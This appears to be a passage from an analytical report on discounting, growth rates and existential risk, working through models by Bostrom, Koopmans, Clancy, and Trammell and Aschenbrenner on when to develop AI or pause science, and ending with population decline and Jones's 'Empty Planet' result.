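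| 50%, 10% | Same as now | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50%, 10% | Twice as good | 9.2 years | 6.7 years |
| 80%, 1% | Same as now | 14.3 years | 75.8 years |
| 80%, 1% | Twice as good | 12.9 years | 27.1 years |
| 80%, 1% | Ten times as good | 11.7 years | 2.6 months |

In the last row, people launch at a risk of almost 80 percent because they are impatient for a much better life and waiting hardly makes the launch safer. But the prospect of a better life doesn't always justify launching immediately. With a starting risk of 50 percent, 10 percent safety progress and a 3 percent discount rate, the best wait is still 3.6 years even if life after success would be infinitely good, because a short wait greatly improves the chance of success.

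If ordinary medicine lowered death rates before the launch to the level expected afterwards, the turning point would be exactly 1, so any improvement in quality of life would make discounting hasten the launch. With life twice as good after success and the same starting risk and safety progress, the best wait would be 47 years without discounting and 14 years at 3 percent. The discount rate therefore matters more to somebody who expects great medical progress without superintelligence, because impatience would be one of the main remaining reasons not to wait.

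It is hard to know which discount rate to use. A person who discounts their own life at 3 percent a year values 1,400 more years of life the same as 33 undiscounted years. Nobody has faced a choice that would test whether people feel this way. They may prefer a benefit now to one next year and still care about their lives several centuries from now.

### Discounting humanity's future

On the impersonal view, the background hazard replaces individual death rates. Suppose this hazard is 0.1 percent a year, safety progress is 10 percent a year, and the world is safe after a successful transition. The turning point is then 1 + 0.001/0.1, or 1.01. Discounting therefore favors an earlier transition if the future after it would be more than 1 percent better than the present, or more than 1 percent more populous at the same quality of life.

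With a starting risk of 20 percent, the best waits are:

| Pure time preference | Future no better than the present | Future vastly better |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 years | 30 years |
| 1% a year | 31 years | 7 years |
| 3% a year | 33 years | none |

Discounting has little effect on the verdict if a successful transition only makes the world safe, but a large effect if it also makes the world much better. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, each year of delay reduces the present value of that better world by 3 percent, while safety progress at first adds only about 2 percentage points a year to an 80 percent chance of survival.

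Pure time preference also undermines the argument from astronomical stakes. Bostrom's cautious estimate for the population of a settled supercluster is about 10^13 times today's population. Discounting at 3 percent a year cancels that factor in about 1,000 years, and discounting at 0.01 percent cancels it in about 300,000 years. Many galaxies in the supercluster are tens of millions of light years away, so even at the lower rate, settling them would be worth almost nothing today. Someone who accepts a constant rate of time preference therefore cannot also treat those distant lives as the main reason to be careful.

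### How discounting can bring the end forward

Discounting can also make people bring about a catastrophe sooner when no better future is available. *Proof for a Case where Discounting Advances the Doomsday* (Koopmans, 1974) considers a constant population that lives on a fixed stock of a resource. Everyone needs a minimum amount to survive, and when the stock runs out, everyone dies. Using more makes life better but makes the stock run out sooner.

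Without discounting, the best plan is to consume the same amount every year. Let c be that amount and v(c) the welfare it gives in a year. Surviving slightly longer adds v(c) per year of extra time, but it requires c units per year, which must come from earlier consumption. If v′(c) is the welfare from one more unit, the cost is c × v′(c). The best level is therefore the one at which

v(c) = c × v′(c)

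People don't simply try to survive as long as possible, because a year at the bare minimum has no value in this model. (Koopmans points out that any model that chooses how long people exist needs some zero point for welfare.)

With a positive discount rate, people consume more at first and gradually cut back, reaching the same level c when the stock runs out. A higher rate makes consumption fall faster and the stock run out sooner. Koopmans proves this for any utility function that meets a few standard conditions.

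As a small example, suppose survival takes one unit a year and the stock is 272 units. Welfare in a year is the natural logarithm of the amount consumed, which makes it zero at the minimum. (The logarithm breaks one technical condition of the proof, but this doesn't affect the result.) The condition above gives c = 2.72 units a year, so the stock lasts 100 years. With a discount rate d, it lasts ln(1 + 100d)/d years:

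| Discount rate | Consumption at the start | Consumption at the end | Years until everyone dies | Total welfare, not discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 2.7 | 100 | 100 |
| 1% | 5.4 | 2.7 | 69 | 93 |
| 3% | 10.9 | 2.7 | 46 | 78 |

At a 3 percent discount rate, the population in the model gives up more than half of its time for a few very comfortable decades. Everyone understands the danger and knows when the end will come, but discounting gives the lost years less weight because they come later.

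Koopmans's model has a moving end date but no transition, so it can't show whether people should delay AI, though it helps explain the reversal in Bostrom's model. Discounting favours choices whose benefits come early and whose harms come late. Launching AI only to live longer brings an immediate danger and a distant benefit, so impatient people wait. Using up Koopmans's resource brings an immediate benefit and a distant disaster, so they go ahead. A technology that quickly made people rich and became dangerous only decades later would resemble Koopmans's resource more than Bostrom's surgery.

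### A year without science

New biological technology may soon let small groups engineer deadly viruses. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024), a research fellow at the funder Open Philanthropy, examines whether speeding up science does more good than harm given this risk. Clancy works out what would happen if all publicly funded and academic science stopped for a year.

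In the model, the pause makes this dangerous period start one year later, in about 2039 instead of 2038, but doesn't make it safer once it begins. The harm from the pause comes much later, because Clancy assumes that discoveries take 20 years to become technology and another 54 to reach the average person. After those 74 years, incomes grow by 0.75 percent instead of 1 percent for one year and never make up the difference. Health progress falls about seven months behind.

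Clancy bases his estimates of the dangers on forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which two groups debated long-term risks and then revised their estimates. Up to 89 participants were superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events over shorter periods, and only 14 were biosecurity experts. Clancy had to convert their answers about particular dates into yearly risks, so the figures below partly reflect his own assumptions. For example, he attributes the whole risk of extinction from engineered viruses to the new dangerous period, which makes a pause look better.

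| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra yearly chance of dying from an engineered virus | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Yearly chance of extinction from one | 0.00016% | 0.023% |
| A pause is better if the future is worth more than | 19,000 present years | 95 present years |
| A pause is better if the discount rate is below | 0.05% | 1.4% |

The last two rows use Clancy's more realistic model of health, in which medical gains slow down and people's lifespans approach a limit.

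If extinction were impossible, the benefits of science would far outweigh its risks. The extra chance of dying would have to reach about 0.13 percent a year, over three times the experts' estimate, before a pause became worthwhile. Using the superforecasters' estimates, Clancy finds that a dollar spent on science does 68 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. With the experts' estimates, it does 48 times as much.

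Extinction changes this because it would also destroy the future after the present era. By a rough conversion of Clancy's results, a year of science is worth about 11 days of the world's present welfare on the superforecasters' estimates, or 8 days on the experts'. A 0.023 percent chance of losing a future worth 95 years of present welfare is also an expected loss of about 8 days. Anyone who takes the experts' risk seriously and expects the future to be worth more than those 95 years should prefer the pause.

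To turn these thresholds into discount rates, Clancy assumes that the population stays constant and incomes keep growing by 1 percent a year. Such a future is worth about 95 present years at a discount rate of 1.4 percent. (The yearly factor printed in the paper, 0.99526, would mean a rate of about 0.5 percent, but 1.4 percent fits the formula.) At a rate of 1 percent, only the experts' forecasts favour a pause. At 3 percent, neither the experts' nor the superforecasters' forecasts do. Clancy mentions that the US government's 2023 guidance on cost-benefit analysis recommends 1.1 percent for the longest periods, which is below the experts' threshold but far above the superforecasters'.

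These thresholds don't necessarily reflect impatience. Clancy gives no weight to pure time preference, but he discounts the benefits of science by 2 percent a year because the world might change so much that past trends stop being a guide. Most of that 2 percent is the chance of transformative AI. The 1.4 percent applies only to the value of what comes after such a change. It could reflect impatience, or a belief that the later world would have a 1.4 percent chance of ending each year.

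Someone who discounts out of impatience would discount everything from today. At 1.4 percent a year, that would reduce the value of the benefits of science by about two thirds, since they take at least 74 years to arrive, and would roughly halve the value of the later era. The experts' forecasts would still favour a pause. If impatience is the only reason for discounting, the rate at which those forecasts stop favouring a pause must therefore be higher than 1.4 percent.

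Clancy trusts the superforecasters more than the experts. Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers also gave lower estimates of extinction risk. The people most worried about AI also gave estimates for natural catastrophes over ten times as high as the least worried did, which suggests general pessimism. And in an earlier study, experts' middle estimates implied 2.75 biological attacks from 2013 to 2022, but apparently only one happened. These are reasonable grounds for doubting the experts, although one attack is very little evidence about the risk of extinction.

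He thinks there is a three in four chance that the superforecasters are right. Even if the experts are right, he thinks a pause may come too late to matter because the dangerous discoveries may already exist, or faster science might reduce the risk by producing defences. He therefore estimates about a 6 percent chance that faster science isn't worth the danger.

Clancy admits that a small chance doesn't settle the question if the loss would be large enough. If faster science left the risk of extinction unchanged in all other cases, a 6 percent chance that the experts' figure applies would still favour a pause for anyone who values the future at more than about 2,000 present years, which corresponds to a discount rate just under 0.2 percent. The possibility that science produces defences would weaken this argument. Clancy prefers to treat faster science and lower risk as separate goals, and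 he distrusts models that reach so far beyond past experience. That caution is sensible, but deciding to continue dangerous research also depends on a view of how much the future is worth.

### Who pays for impatience

In the Forethought essay, Ord objects to using pure time preference to defend faster progress. If progress also brings humanity's end closer, someone who discounts later welfare can favor speeding it up only by caring less about the people who would have lived last. Ord calls this "robbing tomorrow to pay for today".

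In the earlier five-period example with a moving end date, a delay makes each of periods two to five worse by 1 but adds a sixth period worth 5, for a net gain of 1. If each period instead counts for 10 percent less than the one before, the four losses add up to 3.10 and the gain shrinks to 2.95, so going faster looks better.

Ord's charge is strong against people who claim that faster progress benefits humanity as a whole. It doesn't apply to someone who discounts only his own later years, as in Bostrom's model, because that takes nothing from anyone else. "Robbing" is also not quite the right word when the people at the end would never exist, but on the impersonal view the loss of their lives matters whether or not it wrongs anyone.

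The best defence of time preference is that complete impartiality between generations would require too much sacrifice from people now. Nordhaus imagined climate damage that would reduce consumption by 0.1 percent every year from 2200, forever. On Stern's assumptions, the world should be willing to give up 56 percent of a year's consumption today to prevent it. The economist Partha Dasgupta objected that if capital earns 4 percent a year, Stern's assumptions imply in a simple model that people should save 97.5 percent of their income for their richer descendants, which hardly anyone believes they have a duty to do.

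Kenneth Arrow concluded that morality lets each generation give its own interests some extra weight, just as it lets parents do more for their own children than for strangers. This seems right, and it explains why people would refuse to live in poverty so that their descendants could be even richer. A higher γ also removes part of the problem without any time preference, because it means extra money does less for people who are already rich. With γ = 2, the same model implies a saving rate of about 49 percent.

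Parfit answered that a limit on how much people must sacrifice is no reason to think that later suffering matters less. Even if you may refuse to give up half your income for later generations, it doesn't obviously follow that you may risk their extinction to get a new technology ten years earlier.

Arrow's argument also doesn't support a constant discount rate. It gives people a reason to favour themselves, and perhaps their children and grandchildren, but no reason to care less about people in 10,000 years than about people in 9,000. If someone gave the present generation 1,000 times the weight of each later one, a billion years with today's population and quality of life would still count as much as a million years at full weight. At a constant discount rate of 1 percent, those billion years would count as much as only 100 years at full weight.

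## Whether slower growth is safer growth

Discounting can lead an impatient society to accept too much danger for the sake of quick benefits. Even so, Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that slowing all technology together often would not make such a society safer. The newest version of the paper, from December 2025, concludes that the growth rate that gives humanity the best chance of survival is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer.

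The argument has changed a lot since its first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (Aschenbrenner 2019). The Global Priorities Institute, then at Oxford, published a version of the paper in 2020. It described an economy that can develop either ordinary technology or safety technology. As Clancy explains, a larger economy was more dangerous per year in this model, other things equal. Faster growth could still help, because society became rich enough to switch heavily to safety sooner and so lived through fewer dangerous years.

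In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner treated technology itself as the source of danger and assumed that it grows at a fixed rate. They also added a model of transition risk and a simpler argument based on how long the world spends at each level of technology. They concluded that speeding up all technology usually lowers total risk or leaves it unchanged, unless policy fails badly or rapid progress is itself very dangerous. The newest version compares state risk directly with transition risk, which gives more prominence to the possibility that growth is too fast.

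### Less time at each level

In the simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. A given level can include both dangerous things, such as the ability to engineer viruses, and protective ones, such as vaccines. If technology never goes backwards, the world passes through each level once, and the cumulative hazard is the sum over all levels of

hazard rate at that level × time spent there

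Doubling the speed of growth halves the time spent at every level, which halves the cumulative hazard. A cumulative hazard of 1.0 falls to 0.5, and the chance of survival rises from 37 to 61 percent.

Suppose the world has to pass through three stages, after which the hazard is negligible:

| Stage | Hazard rate per year | Years at normal speed | Cumulative hazard | Years at double speed | Cumulative hazard |
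|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1% | 100 | 0.1 | 50 | 0.05 |
| Middle | 1% | 80 | 0.8 | 40 | 0.4 |
| Late | 0.1% | 100 | 0.1 | 50 | 0.05 |
| Total | | 280 | 1.0 | 140 | 0.5 |

People living in year 60 would have good reason to think that faster growth had made the world more dangerous. They face a hazard of 1 percent a year on the fast path, compared with 0.1 percent on the slow path. Over the first century, the risk of catastrophe is 37 percent on the fast path and only 10 percent on the slow path. The fast path is safer only over the whole transition. In slides for a 2025 conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down.

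The argument also requires the hazard to eventually fall towards zero fast enough that the total hazard over time is finite. Otherwise catastrophe is certain whether or not growth temporarily accelerates. Trammell and Aschenbrenner infer that anyone who thinks the hazard is high now, but still hopes for a long future, must hope that more advanced technology will be safer. If it is, reaching it sooner is better in this model.

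Permanent stagnation is the worst choice in the model, because the hazard rate never falls and catastrophe is eventually certain. The paper gives the example of a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through nuclear standoffs and the other dangers of the past century again. If the century were repeated enough times, it would presumably end in catastrophe at least once.

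### Why richer societies might buy more safety

So far there is no reason to expect later technology to be safer. The economic argument that it will be starts from the reason for caution in Jones's model, which is that growth makes life more worth protecting. In *Securing posterity*, an article for Works in Progress, Aschenbrenner points out that people sacrifice much more to prevent deaths today than a hundred years ago. A poor society spends almost everything on consumption, so risk rises as it grows. Once it is rich, it moves resources into safety and risk begins to fall. Economists call a similar rise and fall in pollution an environmental Kuznets curve, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this one an existential risk Kuznets curve.

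In the 2024 model, the technology level A is the most that people could consume. A planner lets them consume a fraction x of it and gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning dangerous products or paying for pandemic detection. Consumption C is then A × x, and the hazard rate is a constant multiplied by

A^α × x^β

where α measures how strongly better technology raises the danger, and β how strongly restraint lowers it. At first the planner gives up nothing, because consumption is scarce and the future isn't worth much, so the hazard rises along with technology. Later the planner cuts consumption until a little more of it would bring as much harm through extra risk as it brings pleasure:

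C^(1−γ) = β × hazard rate × value of the future

Here γ is the curvature of utility, as in Jones's model. If γ is above 1, consumption can make life only so good, so the value of the future approaches a ceiling as people get richer. The hazard rate then has to fall in proportion to C^(1−γ), where C is consumption. With γ = 2, doubling consumption halves the hazard.

Survival is possible in this model only if γ is above 1. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of years, so the total hazard over time grows without limit. If it is below 1, the hazard settles at a positive level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5 as a central estimate from the economic literature.

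Restraint also has to work well enough, which in the model means β must be greater than α. A society that kept its consumption constant and spent all further gains from technology on safety would then become safer. If β were no greater than α, people could avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption fall towards zero, which the paper treats as another way for civilisation to end.

Finally, long-run survival is possible only if growth does not slow down too much. With the paper's example values of α = 1, β = 2 and γ = 1.5, technology has to grow faster than the fifth power of time. (This figure corrects a reversed sign in the paper's formula.) If technology grew only as the fourth power of time, it would still be growing by 4 percent a year in year 100 and 0.4 percent in year 1,000, but catastrophe would be certain in the long run.

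One simulation starts in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Technology grows by 2 percent a year, and the planner discounts the future at the same rate. The hazard rate is about 0.1 percent a year today, peaks at just under 0.2 percent in about 25 years, and in the long run falls by 0.4 percent a year. Consumption eventually grows by only 0.8 percent a year because people give up the rest of their potential growth for safety. The chance of survival from today onwards is about 65 percent, and a sudden leap ten years forward would raise it by 0.7 percentage points.

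These results illustrate how the model works and aren't a forecast. The authors chose α, β and the scale of the hazard to match an assumed hazard today and to make the curve easy to see. Their planner also spends nothing on safety until the peak. They call this "potentially unappealing" but say a small change to the hazard function would fix it without changing the long-run result.

Faster growth also helps because people who expect a richer future have more reason to protect it, even before they become richer themselves. This effect holds at any discount rate, because even an impatient planner cares somewhat about the coming decades. A one-off increase in technology affects safety policy much as a proportional cut in the discount rate would. People who want governments to protect the future, but cannot make them more patient, could therefore try to make them richer.

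It is uncertain how far real societies behave like this. Clancy finds that the data are consistent with the general prediction that societies give safety more priority over growth as they become richer. But people have long experience of dangers such as unsafe factories, whereas nobody could learn from a catastrophe that ended civilisation. Wealth therefore seems more likely to lead to safer cars than to enough protection against engineered viruses.

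### When the pace itself is dangerous

The argument about time at each level doesn't apply to transition risk. Ten experiments that each carry a 1 percent hazard add 0.1 to the cumulative hazard whether scientists run them over ten years or a hundred. Pace is likewise irrelevant to the cumulative hazard in Jones's 2016 model of technology as Russian roulette. Scientists can lower such a risk only by making the experiments safer or never running them.

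A commenter on *Existential risk and economic growth*, the EA Forum thread about the 2019 draft, expected that if growth stopped for a thousand years, the hazard would drop almost to zero because nobody would be inventing anything dangerous. That is right for transition risk, but existing nuclear weapons would remain dangerous even without new inventions.

The total can also depend on how many experiments happen at once. Suppose the hazard rate is proportional to the pace of progress raised to a power, ζ. Doubling the pace multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ but halves the number of years, so the total changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1):

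| ζ | Effect of doubling the pace on total transition risk |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls by 29% |
| 1 | No change |
| 1.5 | Rises by 41% |
| 2 | Doubles |

Faster growth adds risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace. That seems plausible when researchers need to learn from one experiment before they start the next, or when inspectors can examine only a limited number of projects at a time.

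A good policy response could change this result. In the 2024 version, once society has started to make sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk as long as

ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1)

With β and γ both equal to 2, the limit is 3, so speed could help even if the hazard rose with the square of the pace. This is because some safety measures protect against many experiments at once. A city that monitors its wastewater for new diseases pays about the same whether two laboratories are working with dangerous viruses or twenty. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that this doesn't apply to equipment that every laboratory must buy for itself, and they call the model "in no sense a thorough study" of transition risk. The formula is probably more useful for showing how much the answer can vary than for estimating it.

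### The safest growth rate

When both kinds of risk exist, slower growth increases one and may reduce the other. A simple example assumes that the cumulative hazard at a constant growth rate g is

0.004/g + 10g

If growth is half as fast, the first part, state risk, doubles, and the second part, transition risk with ζ = 2, halves. These numbers are only an illustration.

| Growth rate per year | State risk | Transition risk | Cumulative hazard | Chance of survival |
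|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.0 | 0.01 | 4.01 | 2% |
| 1% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 2% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 67% |
| 4% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 8% | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 43% |

The safest rate is 2 percent. If the cumulative hazard is a/g + bg, the safest rate is the square root of a/b. The safest rate doesn't depend very heavily on ζ. If transition risk is still 0.2 at 2 percent growth, the safest rate is about 3.2 percent when ζ is 1.5 and 1.6 percent when ζ is 3. But if ζ is 1 or less, no growth rate is too fast in this example.

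The safest growth rate cannot be zero if there is any state risk. As growth approaches zero, the time the world spends near its present level increases without limit, and so does the state risk, while less and less transition risk is left to remove. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write in the newest version of their paper that the safest rate may be finite but "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive", as quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an article on a business site.

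Whether present growth is too slow depends on how large the two risks are, and nobody has measured either. If the state risk in the example were a hundred times smaller, the safest growth rate would be 0.2 percent a year, which would feel like stagnation.

It also assumes that the future has no fixed end date. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* suggests that stagnation might be better if risk is low now and the peak ahead is very high. Suppose stagnation would leave a hazard of 0.1 percent a year. The cumulative hazard would take 400 years to reach 0.4, the total the world faces if it grows at the safest rate in the table. If the future were going to end in 300 years anyway, stagnation would therefore give the world a better chance of surviving until then, but over a million years it would be disastrous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural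 extinction risk is below one in 870,000 a year, so nature alone is unlikely to end the future within a few centuries.

### Whether technology or consumption causes the danger

Thorstad regards Aschenbrenner's Kuznets curve as the best argument that humanity is passing through a time of perils, but he objects that the 2020 model makes consumption the cause of existential risk. According to the Global Priorities Institute's summary of his *High risk, low reward*, he finds technological growth a more plausible cause of the most worrying risks. If so, the model gives no strong reason to expect those risks to fall as people become willing to consume less. The forum post *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3* similarly questions whether nuclear weapons are like a consumption good. People who consumed less would still know how to build such weapons.

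Trammell and Aschenbrenner say in a footnote that they believe their 2024 model is robust to this criticism. It does answer part of it, because better technology now raises the hazard directly unless policy changes. But since x equals C/A, the hazard can also be written as a constant multiplied by

A^(α−β) × C^β

With α = 1 and β = 2, doubling technology while holding consumption constant halves the hazard. The model therefore still assumes that society can become safer by giving up some of the benefits of new technology. Thorstad's objection now applies to the assumption that β is greater than α.

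The assumption that greater wealth lets a society make itself safer is plausible for some dangers. A richer society can afford better filters, vaccines and monitoring, and can decide not to sell a dangerous product. The assumption is less plausible if a small group could use cheap equipment to make a weapon against which there is no good defence. A possible reply is that if no affordable sacrifice would ever make the world safe, catastrophe will eventually happen however fast the economy grows, so slower growth doesn't help in the long run either.

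The reply is correct about the chance of lasting forever, but people may also care how long civilisation lasts. If catastrophe is certain, it is better in 10,000 years than in 200. The paper notes that when γ is below 1, acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy. Stagnation at a fairly safe level might keep the hazard very low for a long time, while growth could quickly raise it permanently. Someone pessimistic about β could therefore have a good reason to slow growth.

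### When policy fails

The Kuznets curve also depends on a planner who weighs consumption against safety on everyone's behalf. Carl Shulman objected in the forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft that this assumes no policy failure. Governments and companies often gain from a risky technology while most of the danger falls on others, so they can be rich and still spend too little on safety.

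*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that compete to build AGI and divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings the expected arrival of AGI forward, but it can raise or lower the risk once AGI arrives, depending on which side of a cutoff the firms are on. Greater wealth therefore doesn't reliably lead to greater safety.

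Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that policy failure can reduce or reverse their result, and they cite Shulman and Elliott Thornley's argument that present policy is far from optimal even by ordinary economic standards. But they think slowing all technology would lower total risk only if this failure were severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth.

The model's conclusion about faster growth seems fairly robust to governments that always spend too little on safety, but much less robust to governments that respond slowly. Suppose a government always gives the future a tenth of the value that it has under the best policy. With the paper's example values, it would accept about six times as much hazard at each later level of technology (a figure calculated for this report). The hazard would still fall as the society became richer, so faster growth would still shorten the dangerous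 period, though the chance of surviving it would be much lower. If instead a government took the same number of years to respond to every new danger, faster growth would bring more dangers before the first response.

### When safety does not come from growth

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which faster growth is fatal. The hazard rate is the technology level multiplied by 1/(1 + t)², a factor that falls over time at the same pace regardless of how technology changes. This decline could represent the gradual development of treaties, norms or political wisdom.

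| Technology level after t years | Cumulative hazard | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no growth) | 1 | 37% |
| Square root of 1 + t | 2 | 14% |
| 1 + t | Infinite | 0% |

In this case stagnation is the safest of the three paths, because waiting adds very little risk and people keep learning how to protect themselves. This reverses the earlier result, and the only change is that safety comes with time instead of technology. The transition risk in Binder's model also falls while people wait. Much of the disagreement between people who want to slow down and people who want to speed up may come from different assumptions about whether safety comes with time or technology.

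In Gan's model of an AI takeoff, half of the hazard is state risk, so taking twice as long without gaining extra safety knowledge would raise the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 87.5 percent. Extra knowledge would have to cut the hazard by a third to cancel this increase. If safety research is as productive as Gan estimates from other people's judgments, about five more months of it before the takeoff would be enough.

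Technologies may also advance at different rates. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, a forum post, uses nuclear power as an example. The campaign against it was not meant to promote coal, but demand for electricity kept growing, so delaying nuclear power led to more coal use. This is a good warning that the rest of society keeps changing when one technology is stopped. It doesn't count against differential development, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree may reduce pandemic risk more than changing the speed of all science.

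In their slides, they list three things someone would have to believe before preferring faster AI development on these grounds. The first is that AI will soon speed up technological progress in general. The second is that the hazard depends mainly on the level of technology, or rises not much more than proportionally with the pace of progress. The third is that policymakers will balance consumption and safety well. They add that the result has no bearing on how strictly to regulate the use of AI or whether to slow particular kinds of AI development.

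*AI acceleration*, a Faster, Please! newsletter article about the paper's 2024 version, ends with the much stronger claim that "Slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all." Someone who accepts all the conditions could reach that view, but the paper doesn't establish them. Anyone who thinks that AI is unusually dangerous, that its dangers grow quickly with the pace of development, or that governments respond slowly has a reason to reject at least one condition.

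### A pause and a slower growth rate

A one-off pause adds much less state risk than permanently slower growth. In the example where the safest growth rate is 2 percent, permanently halving that rate raises the cumulative hazard from 0.4 to 0.5 and lowers the chance of survival from 67 to 61 percent. A ten-year pause at a level where the hazard is 0.1 percent a year adds 0.01 to the cumulative hazard and lowers the chance of survival by less than one percentage point. The pause would offset this added risk if it reduced all later hazard by 2.5 percent.

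At a hazard of 1 percent a year, the same ten years would add 0.1, as much as halving growth forever. So, as in Gan's scenario, pausing before a dangerous peak is better than pausing at it, if people can use the time equally well.

If technology catches up with its old schedule after a pause, total risk can fall, but the reduction comes entirely from the rush to catch up, which would have been possible without the pause. Suppose a ten-year pause at a hazard of 0.1 percent a year leads to a rush that shortens a later stage, with a hazard of 1 percent a year, by ten years. The pause adds 0.01 to the cumulative hazard and the rush removes 0.1. If ζ is above 1, the rush also adds transition risk, which could cancel the gain.

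If growth is above the safest rate, slowing it lowers the total risk even if nobody learns anything from the extra time. In the example, cutting growth from 4 percent to 2 percent lowers the cumulative hazard from 0.5 to 0.4, because fewer dangerous experiments happen at once. A pause without learning does not lower the total risk, because the same experiments happen later at the same pace.

The difference remains even when the average speed is the same. Suppose one society grows steadily at 1.8 percent a year, and another grows at 2 percent but stops for one year in every ten. Both take equally long to reach each level, so on average both have a state risk of about 0.22. The first society has a transition risk of 0.18, while the second has 0.20 because it does all its experimenting at the higher pace. The second society would need to make some safety progress during its pauses to be as safe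 as the first.

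## Postponing population decline

Growth also depends on how many people there are, and that number may soon begin to fall. The demographic transition is the change from high birth and death rates to low ones. Death rates usually fall first, so the population grows quickly until birth rates follow. The world's population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 6.2 billion in 2000 (IPS Noticias, *Ignorar las realidades demográficas*, 2026). Most people expected birth rates to settle at about two children per woman, after which the population would level off. The fear is that birth rates will instead stay below that number, in which case the population would keep shrinking indefinitely.

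### When the peak might come

*World Population Prospects 2024* (UN, 2024) projects that the world's population will grow from 8.2 billion to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. The UN puts the chance of a peak this century at 80 percent, up from 30 percent a decade earlier, according to ThePrint's *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates*. In 2100 the projected decline is only about 0.1 percent a year.

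Population decline could start much sooner. Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026) describes a UN scenario with low birth rates, in which the population peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053 and falls to 7 billion by 2100. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think world fertility is probably below replacement already. They find downward trends in 219 of 236 countries and no sign of levelling off, according to their abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). They estimate that the population will peak in 2056, three decades earlier than in the UN's main projection, according to a late August report by Aris, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026).

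Fertility falls below replacement decades before the population shrinks, because the large generations already alive still have children. This momentum makes forecasts for the next few decades fairly reliable. The UN's 1968 projection for the year 2000 was wrong by only 4.6 percent. But momentum is of little help in forecasting the population in the 2200s, which depends on the choices of people whose parents haven't been born yet.

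*With a Whimper*, by the economists Geruso and Spears (2023), uses UN projections to 2100, then assumes that all countries converge to the same low fertility. At the 2020 US rate of 1.66 children per woman, fewer than 30 billion births would remain, compared with about 120 billion so far. Their 2025 book, *After the Spike*, is named for this rise and fall in population. In *Depopulation and Longtermism*, a summary of the published chapter, Geruso calls persistently low fertility the most likely future.

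At 1.66 children per woman, yearly births would fall below 10 million by 2445. Geruso and Spears call this marker arbitrary and add that the world last had so few births around 800 BCE. The comparison makes the future look emptier than it would be, because if people live to 80, 10 million births a year would sustain about 800 million people, roughly the world's population in the eighteenth century.

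### What thirty more years are worth

Suppose that the population peaks at 10 billion and then falls by 1 percent a year forever. If N is the population at the peak and η the rate of decline, the person-years still to come are

N / η = 10 billion / 0.01 = 1 trillion

If the population instead stays at 10 billion for another 30 years before the same decline begins, those years add 0.3 trillion person-years, a gain of 30 percent. The percentage gain is the length of the postponement multiplied by η, so it is larger when the decline is faster. The table assumes 30-year generations and a replacement level of 2.1 children. The last column comes from Geruso and Spears.

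| Children per woman | Yearly decline | Person-years after the peak | Gain from 30 more years at the peak | Births fall below 10 million in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.5% | 1.9 trillion | 15% | 2660 |
| 1.66 | 0.8% | 1.3 trillion | 24% | 2445 |
| 1.5 | 1.1% | 0.9 trillion | 34% | 2345 |
| 1.2 | 1.9% | 0.5 trillion | 56% | 2280 |

Some assumptions that mattered a lot for AI hardly matter here. If humanity were going to end 300 years after the peak in any case, the gain would still be almost 30 percent, because few people would have been alive in the years that the postponement pushes past the end. Discounting at 3 percent a year from the peak reduces the gain only to about 20 percent, since the extra lives come early.

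Whether the postponement lasts matters more. If the population later fell by 2 percent a year until it returned to its old path, the gain would be only 7 percent. A policy that mainly persuaded people to have the same number of children earlier might have this effect.

The estimated benefit of postponing the decline depends mostly on the assumption that few people live after it. If the population stopped falling at 1 billion and stayed there for a million years, the extra 30 years would add only about 0.03 percent to total person-years. Geruso and Spears discuss the philosopher William MacAskill's illustration of a future in which 10 billion people live on Earth for 500 million years. The 0.3 trillion person-years gained by postponement are about one part in 17 million of that future. Raising the chance of such a future by one in 17 million would therefore be worth as much as all the extra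 lives. On the impersonal view, the main question is then whether postponing the decline makes a long future more likely or better.

### Fewer people, fewer ideas

One reason to think it would make the future better is that people discover things. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, starts from the fact that anyone can use an idea without using it up. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, and a larger population adds to that stock faster. In the simplest version of the model, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the number of people. A constant population then gives steady growth forever. If the population falls at a rate η, the growth rate falls at the same rate, and income approaches a ceiling:

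final income = current income × e^(g/η)

where g is the current growth rate. If g and η are both 1 percent, people end up about 2.7 times as rich as they are now. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" result, because living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes.

In this version, total future progress depends on the number of future person-years. Putting the 30-year postponement into Jones's equations raises the ceiling on income from 2.7 to 3.7 times its current level.

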